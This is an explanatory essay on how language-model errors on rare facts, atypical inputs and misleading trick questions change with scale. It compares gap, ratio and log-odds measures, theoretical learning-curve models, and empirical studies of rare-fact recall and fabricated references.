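# Do AI errors on rare hard cases shrink with scale as fast as errors on easy ones?

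## Rare, atypical and misleading cases, and how to compare error rates

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Larger models that train on more text make fewer mistakes on average, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers describe it with formulas called scaling laws. But an average doesn't show which kinds of mistakes remain. If a new model does much better on nineteen everyday questions out of twenty and no better on the twentieth, its score still rises sharply.

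Errors on unusual cases matter a lot when a model reads heart scans or drives a car, so it is useful to know whether they shrink as models improve, and whether they shrink as fast as other errors. This is hard to determine because people use "hard case" for several different things, and "as fast" has at least three meanings, which can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

### Three kinds of case

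A few facts appear constantly on the web, while most hardly ever appear. These rare facts make up the long tail. Each kind of case in it is rare, but together they are a sizeable share of the total. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reviewed the research on the long tail in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found no agreed definition. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for a case to belong to the long tail. This seems right, since some of the problems people attribute to rarity have little to do with how often a case appears.

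A **rare case** is one that seldom occurs, in the training data or in use, whether or not it is difficult. For example, few people know the opening hours of a village library, but they are easy to learn from the notice on the door. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave four-option quiz questions to 30 models whose weights anyone can download. All 30 correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a town in India. Only four could say what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a market trader, fewer than the seven or eight expected from guessing, although the film is surely more famous than the sphere. Mosolova and Seddah suspect that encyclopedic sources cover popular culture less systematically.

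An **atypical case** is a member of a familiar category that lacks the category's usual features. A penguin is an atypical bird. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023), the source of that example, defines the atypicality of an input x as −max log P(x | y), where the maximum is over the categories y. Atypicality is high when x looks improbable even under the category that fits it best. The paper measures a category's rarity separately, as −log P(y). With the categories bird, fish and dog, a penguin photo could be highly atypical even if "bird" is a common label. The classifiers it tested, now several years old, were less accurate and more overconfident on both atypical inputs and rare categories.

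Atypical cases can be very common. *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* (Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,501 heart attacks in Brazilian hospitals and reports that almost 40% of the patients lacked typical chest pain. Only 4.8% had no chest or upper-abdominal pain. Where the registry recorded deaths, 9.0% of those pain-free patients died in hospital, against 1.3% of patients with typical pain, though the comparison is not adjusted for age or other illness. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026) discourages both "typical" and "atypical", because doctors apply "atypical" more often to women and it may delay their diagnosis. In its statistical sense, "atypical" does not imply that a case deserves less attention.

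A **misleading case** has familiar surface features that suggest a wrong answer, plus a detail that rules that answer out. The best-known example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They need to drive, because walking would leave the car at home. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time. "Walk" is a tempting answer because questions about short trips are so ordinary. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected similar cases, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes.

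A single case can be all three at once. But memorising more facts obviously helps a model with the library's opening hours, and there is no obvious way it helps with the car wash, so we shouldn't expect one answer for all three kinds of case.

### Hard for people, hard for models

Difficulty for people only weakly predicts difficulty for models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a set of questions about the Arabic language, the median model scored 58% on the questions that people rated easy, 50% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones.

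In the quiz study, Mosolova and Seddah gave five French speakers questions on the topics where models did worst. The people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models scored near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, at every level. If a model has learned nothing about a topic, even the beginner questions will be hard for it. With five people this is only a pilot study, but the pattern fits *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), which found that questions hard for people were often trivial for models. When models estimated how hard students would find a question, their estimates were closer to one another than to the students' results, and larger models' estimates were no better.

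Some researchers therefore label a question hard if models fail it, but what this label refers to is unclear. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) looked for what distinguishes 894 medical exam questions labelled hard in this way from the rest. The hard questions were longer, with a median of 61 words against 27, but they also came from a different mix of datasets. After correction for that mix, hard questions looked like others from the same source.

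Labels of this kind may also become outdated. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple read-outs on the internal activity of 60 models to predict how hard a maths problem was. The best read-out reached a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for people and 0.58 with difficulty for models. The two sets of problems differ in more than who attempted them, so these correlations are not strictly comparable. Better evidence is that, as one small model improved in training, its read-out for human difficulty got stronger and the one for model difficulty got weaker.

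### What can grow

"Scaling up" can mean increasing any of several things. A model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it, from a few billion upwards. Its *training data* is the text it learns from, often trillions of words or word-pieces. Together these largely determine the training compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training. *Reasoning training* comes later. The developer has the model work through problems in text and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in areas where a computer can check them, such as mathematics or programming. *Thinking time* is the amount of text a model generates on a problem before it answers, and a user can often change it without retraining the model.

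There is decent evidence that model size and longer reasoning improve different abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated over 16,000 test questions on 18 demands, including atypicality, and profiled 15 models. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while scores for logic, quantitative reasoning and abstraction were higher in models built to reason at length. This suggests that more parameters should help with rare facts and more reasoning with misleading questions, though that is a guess from averages. Size is also only a rough guide when comparing model families. On Mosolova and Seddah's English questions, which cover 110 topics, the 7-billion-parameter Salamandra scored 59%, while Qwen3.5-27B, nearly four times as large, scored 50%.

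### What "as fast" can mean

Suppose an older model gets 10% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones wrong, and its successor gets 1.2% and 14.3% wrong. Did errors on the hard cases shrink as fast as errors on the easy ones?

| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, easy cases | 10% | 1.2% |
| Error rate, hard cases | 60% | 14.3% |
| Gap (hard minus easy) | 50 points | 13 points |
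| Error ratio (hard divided by easy) | 6 | about 12 |
| Odds of being right, easy cases | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| Odds of being right, hard cases | 2 to 3 | 6 to 1 |
| Hard cases' share of all errors, if 5% of cases are hard | 24% | 38% |

Three measures give different but correct descriptions of the same two models. Hard cases are catching up quickly as measured by the *gap*, but falling behind as measured by the *error ratio*, since a hard case used to be six times as likely to go wrong as an easy one and is now about twelve times as likely. The odds of being right rose ninefold in both groups, so hard and easy cases improved equally by that measure.

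*Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) describes the same pattern in American infant mortality. Between 1950 and 1988, the gap between Black and White infants narrowed from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the Black rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07 times the White rate. The paper also shows that when both rates fall, the ratio falls only if the gap shrinks by a larger percentage than the lower rate does. In the invented example, easy errors fell by 88% and the gap by 74%, so the ratio rose. Keeping it at six would have required a hard-case error rate of 7.3%, a nineteenfold rise in the odds of a correct answer on hard cases.

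*Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* found that gaps and ratios both depend on the overall level of the outcome, so neither is neutral. For example, if half of all easy cases go wrong, the error rate on hard cases can be at most twice the rate on easy ones. The same study points to examples where relative inequality stayed low while mortality fell, so the ratio tends to widen as overall rates fall, but it does not always do so.

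*Log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds of being right, are the fairest starting point for comparing the effect of scale on the two groups. Multiplying the odds by nine adds 2.2 to the log-odds, whatever a group's starting accuracy. Standard statistical models of exam results assume that the log-odds of a right answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. On that assumption, an AI model that improves with no special strength or weakness on hard cases gains the same log-odds on every question. The error ratio still doubles, and if the equal gains continued it would keep rising until it levelled off near 13.5. A rising ratio alone is therefore weak evidence that scale improves ability less on hard cases.

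Out of 1,000 cases, 50 of them hard, the older model makes 125 errors, 30 of them on hard cases. The newer model makes about 19, with 7 on hard cases. Errors fall on both easy and hard cases, but the hard cases, which are only 5% of the total, now account for more than a third of the remaining errors, up from 24%. This shift matters more if mistakes on hard cases do more harm.

### Ceilings and floors

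Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so once the newer model gets 98.8% of easy cases right, it can gain only 1.2 points more on them, and almost any progress on hard cases will narrow the accuracy gap between the two groups. Tests also stop distinguishing between good models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the leading models cluster near the top of the observed scores and are statistically indistinguishable. They found that nearly half of 60 widely used tests were saturated.

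When a model gets nearly every easy question right, the ratio of its hard error rate to its easy error rate becomes unreliable. An error rate of 1.2% on 500 easy questions is six wrong answers, and with so few, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. If the hard error rate is 14.3%, the ratio could then be anywhere from about 5 to more than 30. Faulty answer keys distort the ratio more subtly and can hide most of an increase. If 1% of the keys in both groups are wrong, and the model loses the point each time, a true rise from 6 to 12 is measured as a rise from 5.5 to 6.9.

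Multiple choice also puts a floor under scores, because guessing among four options earns 25%. On the hard questions in the English-Swedish study, language made a difference of at most 2.4 points for any common type of question. The study rightly calls this weak evidence that language hardly matters there, because models were near chance in both languages and guessing tends to produce similar scores in either one.

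### Choosing hard questions by a model's failures

A common way to build a hard test is to run a model on a set of questions and keep the ones it gets wrong. Any later model will then look better on those questions, even if it hasn't improved at all.

If hard questions are defined as those an older model got wrong, a newer model will appear to improve on them even if it is no better overall. Suppose both models are right 80% of the time. By definition, the older one scores 0% on the hard questions and 100% on the easy ones. The newer one will score above 0% on the hard questions unless it fails on exactly the same ones, which models don't do. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. At 0.45, the newer model would get 44% of the hard questions and 89% of the easy ones right, so performance would appear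 to rise by 44 points on hard cases and fall by 11 on easy ones.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the practice with 18 models, using each in turn as the filter. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of models changed with the choice of filter, and models that shared a base with the filter did especially badly. The surviving questions also included more that human annotators had disagreed on, so some of the "errors" are disputes about the answer, which scale will not remove. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can remove all the questions that test a skill the filtering model already has.

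The practice continues. Wu and colleagues kept a question only if a strong model, the "solver", failed it, and when the solver spotted the trap too easily, they had the question rewritten to hide it better. The best of the twelve models they then tested avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. They say the test is meant to expose weaknesses and does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. That caveat tends to be left out when people quote the headline number.

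One way round this is to score a question's difficulty for each model from the other models' answers only, as *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* does. With four models, a question counts as hard for one of them only when the other three all fail it. A better way is to choose the hard cases before any model has answered. Li and colleagues did this for 100 everyday scenarios, using human raters and an inclusion rule fixed in advance. But they used the same ratings to choose the scenarios and to calculate the human score, and they point out that this selection makes people look a little better than they should.

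## What mathematical models of learning predict

Theorists can predict how fast errors should fall by assuming a learning rule and how often each item occurs. This requires no test set or answer key, but the predictions are only as good as the assumptions. The models are fairly consistent in predicting that errors on rare items should fall much later than errors on common ones, and that rare items should make up most of the remaining errors. Most of the models don't include misleading cases, and the few that do give conflicting predictions about how scale affects them.

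### Learning an item the first time it appears

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) describes what is probably the simplest model of this kind. Each training example contains an item, such as a word, and its correct label, and the learner stores these in a lookup table. It labels an item correctly if that item appeared in training and fails otherwise, because nothing it has stored about other items helps.

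Suppose an item makes up a fraction f of all examples. The probability that a random example is not that item is 1 − f, so the probability that none of n independent examples is that item is (1 − f)^n, which is very close to e^(−nf) when f is small.

| Item's share of examples | Chance it is still unseen after 10,000 examples | After 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.0045% | Less than 1 in 10^434 |
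| One in a million | 99.0% | 36.8% |

A hundred times more data eliminates the errors on the more common item but still leaves the rarer one unknown more than a third of the time. The error rate depends only on nf, the number of examples times the item's frequency, so an item a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as much data to reach the same error rate. The error rate on the one-in-a-million item falls to 0.0045% after ten million examples.

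The ratio of the rarer item's error to the more common item's grows exponentially with n. It is about 22,000 after ten thousand examples and far too large to measure after a million. The gains in log-odds also differ, unlike in the earlier invented example. Going from ten thousand examples to a million adds about 5 to the log-odds of a right answer on the rarer item and about 990 on the more common one. In this model, rare items therefore improve more slowly by both measures. A real test would show a much smaller difference, because occasional slips and faulty answer keys keep the measured error on common items well above zero.

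### Many abrupt curves, one smooth average

In a single training run, the learner goes from always wrong to always right on an item at one particular example. The average error of real models, however, tends to fall smoothly as a power law, meaning each tenfold increase in data cuts it by the same factor. Hutter's model shows how abrupt learning of individual items is compatible with a smooth fall in average error.

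An item contributes to the error rate when it comes up in the test, which has probability f, and was absent from all n training examples, which has probability (1 − f)^n. The overall error rate is therefore the sum of f(1 − f)^n over all items. If every item were equally common, this sum would fall exponentially with n, just as one item's error does. Suppose instead that frequencies follow a power law, so that the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)) for some α above zero.

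After n examples, the learner knows most of the items with a frequency well above 1/n and few of those well below it. Setting i^(−(1+α)) equal to 1/n puts the boundary at roughly rank n^(1/(1+α)). The combined frequency of all items beyond rank r is proportional to r^(−α). Substituting the boundary rank for r gives a remaining error proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)), a power law. The error on each item still drops in a jump, but the jumps occur at every scale of n and each removes only a small part of the total error, so the overall curve looks smooth. Psychologists have found a similar averaging effect in human practice curves.

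A hundred times more data cuts the error tenfold when α = 1, but by only about a third when α = 0.1, where much more of the total lies in the tail.

With α = 1, the formula also predicts that after n training examples, about 84% of the remaining errors fall on items rarer than one in n, and under 1% on items more than four times as common as that. This threshold drops from one in ten thousand after ten thousand examples to one in a million after a million. So any fixed list of rare items eventually becomes easy, even though most of the errors at every stage fall on items rarer than the current threshold.

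Hutter tested the model on the first 20,469 words of a book. The power law fitted reasonably well at first, but later the error fell faster than predicted because a book contains a limited number of different words. He calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", and its obvious limitation is that it can't generalise. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's model with one in which hidden rules, stacked in levels, generate the data. In the second model, the learning curve is S-shaped, and the amount of data needed to learn the rules grows exponentially with the number of levels. Frequency matters less when there are rules to find, and even a common item can stay unlearned for a long time if the rule behind it involves enough levels.

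### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea from labels to skills and from data to model size. They assume a network's abilities come in separate units, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. A unit might be a fact or a procedure such as adding numbers. In their model, networks learn the most-used units first, and how often each unit is useful follows a power law with exponent 1 + α.

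If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters has room for a number of units proportional to N, and the remaining error is proportional to N^(−α). If a unit instead needs some minimum number of training examples, the error falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(1+α)), which is Hutter's exponent again. A network doesn't learn a rare skill until it is large enough to have room for it, or until the data include it often enough.

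They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each input named one subtask and supplied 100 random bits, and the network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. On each subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. The average loss followed a smooth power law, as the theory requires. This shows that the mechanism can work on data designed to suit it.

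The pattern is less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured loss on about 10 million word-pieces for the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Some predictions improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. They explain this by proposing that most predictions draw on many units. That explanation could fit almost any gradual curve, so the data barely test it. They describe the assumption that everything comes in discrete units as probably their riskiest.

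The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of only 0.083, so ten times as many parameters cut it by about 17%. Taken literally, the theory would then imply such a long tail of rarely used skills that a network that had learned the million most-used ones would still lack the one it needed about 30% of the time. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps, so errors fall faster over a training run than it implies.

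### Examples that appear only once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied how a learner should treat an example unlike anything else in its training data. He models each category as a mixture of subgroups. Photos of birds, for instance, include many species seen from many angles, and some subgroups contribute only one photo. If that photo's subgroup has a frequency of about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, similar photos will probably turn up later, and memorising its label will help classify them. But the photo could also be an outlier that will never recur. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so to catch the useful examples the learner has to memorise all of them, including some with wrong labels.

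Here, a model has memorised an example's label if its chance of getting that label right is much higher than it would have been after training on the same data without that example.

Feldman considers a case with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common categories, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the one-off examples does about 7 percentage points worse. Anything that limits memorisation should therefore reduce accuracy most on rare subgroups, and Feldman cites evidence that it does. On a dataset of house-number photos, a training method that prevents memorisation to protect privacy reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for ordinary training. The examples such methods get wrong tend to look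 unusual.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later experiments on images and text support the theory, but that it is unclear how far the theory applies beyond strongly long-tailed data. The theory covers atypical cases only if they are rare, so it mostly doesn't apply to those as common as heart attacks without typical chest pain.

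In n examples, the expected share that appear only once is the sum of f(1 − f)^(n−1) over all items, which is exactly Hutter's error rate after n − 1 examples. Counting these one-offs therefore gives an estimate of the total frequency of items not yet seen, even when the true frequencies are unknown. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the count into a lower limit on false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data reveals. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

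s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of facts that appear once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The corrections are large in small datasets. With perfect calibration and a million examples, they take away 12 of the 20 percentage points. With a billion they take away only one.

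The formula does not include model size, so a larger model trained on the same text would face the same limit on these facts. It would improve only if it trained on additional text that repeated them.

The limit applies to a model that has only been trained to predict text. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know" instead of making false statements about rare facts, and a model that always answered this way would make no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved an earlier form of the result, found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear several times in its training text, or to fail at systematic tasks such as arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the earlier form gives no minimum error rate once the training text is large enough compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it.

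### Trying the same problem many times

The formula (1 − f)^n also applies when a trained model gets several tries at one problem. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A hundred tries almost never all fail when p is 10%, but they all fail 90% of the time when p is 0.1%. At that lower rate, a thousand tries all fail 37% of the time.

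On any single problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of tries, k. But earlier experiments had found that the average failure rate over many problems falls only as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The simplest example is a set of problems whose success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). It is 50% after one try, 10% after nine and 1% after ninety-nine. Easy problems are solved quickly, and the ones still unsolved after ninety-nine tries have an average success rate of only about 1%.

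Their general result is that, for large k, the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A smaller b means that more problems have p near 0. At b = 0.3, making ten times as many tries only halves the failure rate. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the other side of the theorem, that the average failure rate falls faster than any power law if the density of problems vanishes fast enough near p = 0.

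Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with results from Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems. Failures on each problem fell exponentially, and the success rates had the pile-up near zero that the theorem requires. But a problem with no successes in ten thousand tries could have a true success rate of one in a million or exactly zero, and the data can't distinguish the two. This matters because if some problems had a rate of exactly zero, the average failure rate could never fall below their share of the set.

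### How training changes the hard tail

The analysis so far takes the success rates as given. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) works out how they change as a model trains on more examples. The model is deliberately simple. It predicts a single number from fixed features of the input, and training adjusts only the last, linear layer.

Each item has a hidden precision τ. Its correct answer varies randomly around a mean, with variance proportional to 1/τ, so items with small τ are hard to predict. Precision follows a gamma distribution, in which the probability of a value below t is proportional to t^(β/2) when t is small. An attempt succeeds if the prediction is within a fixed distance of a newly drawn answer.

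Failures then have two sources. For a model that has learned the averages perfectly, the chance of success on a hard item is proportional to √τ. The share of items with a success rate below s is therefore proportional to s^β, and by the theorem above the average failure rate falls as k^(−β). A model with less training also misses many items of ordinary difficulty, because its prediction is far from the average value. These add a second tail, with an exponent γ(N) that depends on the number of training examples N and is inversely proportional to the model's average squared error. The total failure rate is

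C₁k^(−β) + C₂(N)k^(−γ(N)).

At large k the term that falls more slowly dominates, so the slope is min(β, γ(N)), whichever exponent is smaller.

Suppose β is 2.5 and γ starts at 0.5. Ten times as many tries then cuts failures about threefold. Halving the squared error raises γ to 1, and the same increase in tries cuts failures tenfold. Halving it twice more raises γ to 4, but the slope is capped at β, so the cut is about 300-fold. By then, training has removed the items that were hard only because the model knew too little, and those left in the tail are hard because of the task itself. More training still lowers the curve a little but no longer makes it steeper.

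Besides the linear layer, the result assumes that a perfect checker recognises any successful try, that the tries are independent, and that an item's difficulty is unrelated to its features or to the size of the model's error. The last assumption is doubtful for language models, which probably know least about the items that are hard for other reasons. The set-up also compares one prediction with many draws of the answer, whereas pass@k compares many outputs with one answer. Levi argues that swapping the two roles leaves the exponents unchanged. But in his argument the scatter of the outputs doesn't depend on the item's difficulty, and that dependence produced β, so this step looks weak.

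Levi tested the prediction on real data twice. In the first test he used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photos that many people sorted into ten categories, and took disagreement between people as a sign of difficulty. He froze an image network, ResNet-18, and trained only a linear layer on top. The slope rose with more training examples and then levelled off, as predicted. However, he treated the categories' code numbers, 0 to 9, as quantities and drew the answers from the same bell-shaped distribution that the theory assumes, so only the spread of difficulty came from people.

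The second test is closer to how people use language models. A larger model, Flan-T5-XL, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and a small one, Flan-T5-small, trained on between 10 and 6,309 of those solutions. Again the slope rose and levelled off. Because the test used only one small student model, the plateau could reflect what that student was able to learn. Levi acknowledges that the plateau depends on the choice of student and teacher, and that a stronger model may make a task simpler and so change β. The limit therefore applies to one architecture as it trains on more data, and a larger model might have a different limit.

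### Missing knowledge and wrong defaults

Most of these models describe missing knowledge. Hutter's learner gives no answer to an unseen item, and the birthday argument concerns facts that the data don't determine. In Michaud and colleagues' model, a skill is absent until the network acquires it. Feldman's ideal learner does have a default answer for an unseen item, but it is the most likely label given everything else, and nothing biases the learner away from the truth. Levi's undertrained model can be confidently far off on an item, but its errors are equally likely to go in either direction, and they shrink with more data.

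A model that lacks a fact scores about as well as guessing, but a model with a strong wrong default can score close to zero. The near-chance scores on obscure quiz topics therefore look like missing knowledge, and the answer "walk to the car wash" looks like a wrong default.

The clearest mathematical account comes from majority voting, where a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. On a yes-or-no question, adding votes pushes accuracy towards 100% if a single answer is right more than half the time, and towards zero if it is right less than half the time. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that average accuracy can therefore rise and then fall when a test mixes the two kinds of question. For example, if the model's success rate is 80% on the easy 70% of questions and 40% on the hard 30%, average accuracy is 68% with one vote and 77% with nine.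 It then falls back towards 70% as votes are added, because the majority answer ends up wrong on every hard question.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports data on this from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, judging the work of coding agents. On the one-fifth of items that a single judgement usually got wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 0.0% with nine. The nine-vote accuracy had to be zero because the same nine runs determined which items were in that group, but the formula predicts a decline even without this selection.

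The benefit of extra tries on a misleading case therefore depends on how the final answer is chosen. If the right answer comes up 5% of the time, a hundred tries with a perfect checker succeed 99.4% of the time, while a majority vote almost never succeeds. Agreement between tries doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that repeated answers may agree because the system reliably makes the same mistake.

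None of this explains where a wrong default comes from, or whether a larger model would still have it. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, it comes from the model's design. An older kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities for "her mind" and "his mind" in each, and it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A model that uses more of the sentence could get both right, so here a better design would remove the error at once.

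Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, describe a case, in theory and experiments, where larger models did better on average but worse on the groups that a misleading cue got wrong. Suppose a cue, such as a watery background in photos of water birds, gives the right answer for most of the training data. A network that relies on the cue has to memorise only the few exceptions, and training favours solutions that need less memorising. A larger network has room to memorise those exceptions, so it can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new exceptions. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) adds that a network picks up such a cue in its first steps of training if the cue works for a large enough majority of the training data.

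Larger models don't always do worse on the smaller groups. Sagawa and colleagues' result came from training that gave those groups extra weight. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that with ordinary training, larger models did no worse on those groups, and often did better if they had already been trained on other data.

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied a learner whose data mostly follow a rule but include a fraction of examples with random labels. With enough spare capacity, the learner can both learn the rule and memorise the exceptions. But because the exceptions are random, memorising one doesn't help predict another. In Feldman's model, by contrast, a memorised example helps with every later case from the same subgroup. These theories'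 predictions for misleading cases therefore depend largely on whether exceptions resemble one another, and each theory assumes an answer.

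## Recall of rare facts in larger models

The theories of missing knowledge predict that models learn common facts early and rare ones much later. Researchers can check this by asking language models factual questions without giving them a search tool, then sorting the answers by how rare each fact is. Larger models clearly recall more of the rare facts, but it is less clear whether recall improves as much with size for rare facts as for common ones.

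### Counting how often a fact appears

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that could have taught a model each fact. For the question of where Dante was born, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand. The counts are rough, because only about 60% of the documents in a sample the researchers read contained anything relevant to the question.

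Questions about rare facts might also be harder for other reasons. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had lost many documents, so the number of relevant documents itself matters. Both versions did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, so the experiment can't show much about the rarest facts.

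Across BLOOM models of different sizes, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line suggested that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well, over 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM. This extrapolation is shaky because if accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, it rises slowly at first and then steepens, and a straight line through the slow part greatly overstates the size needed.

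Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, wrote 14,000 questions about subjects with very different numbers of Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo scored 16% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. On all 14,000 questions, the scores were 25% and 35%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that scale mostly helps with popular facts.

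Their figures imply that accuracy on the other 10,000 questions rose from about 29% to 41%. The odds of a right answer therefore rose by about 75% on those questions and by only 25% on the least popular ones, so rare facts gained less in log-odds too. But guessing could account for much of this difference. For example, models can often guess a person's nationality from the name. If guesses contributed 12 points to every score, then without them the odds would have risen by about 80% on the least popular questions and 110% on the rest, a much smaller gap. The two models also came from different developers and differed in more than size.

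### A formula for size and rarity

In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues make the most direct attempt to combine model size and topic rarity in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They estimated how common each topic is in training text by counting the matching works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. It lists 8.6 million works on energy and 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

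The models produced 8,913 references. A service called SourceVerify searched for each one and scored its title, authors, year and other details, deducting marks for details that contradicted the real publication. Another AI model scored the reference's relevance. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1. The smallest model often gave almost no useful references. For example, eight of its nine political science references were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

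Smith and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to 16 of the models, which have between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds to a number between 0 and 1. The formula treats quality as a probability, though it is not strictly one. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 to the log-odds of quality, and a tenfold increase in works adds 0.46.

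A model therefore needs about twice as many parameters (10^(0.46/1.48)) to reach the same quality on a topic that is ten times rarer, and about nine times as many on one that is a thousand times rarer. This is a much smaller increase than in Hutter's lookup table, where an item a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as much data. But the comparison is loose, because the number of works on a topic doesn't measure how often the training text mentions any one of them.

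The largest model with a known size was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. Their rounded coefficients give a smaller number. A score of 0.90 means log-odds of 2.20, so

log₁₀ P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.46 × 1.51)/1.48 = 4.52,

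and P is about 33,000 billion, or 33 trillion. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, since the unrounded coefficients could raise the answer to 35 trillion at most.

Both numbers are quite uncertain. If the 1.48 moves up or down by its standard error of 0.09 and the other coefficients stay the same, the answer ranges from 18 to 66 trillion. The formula also predicts a score of 0.56 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on rural school dropout, but the model actually scored 0.43. Starting from that score, the same slope gives about 76 trillion.

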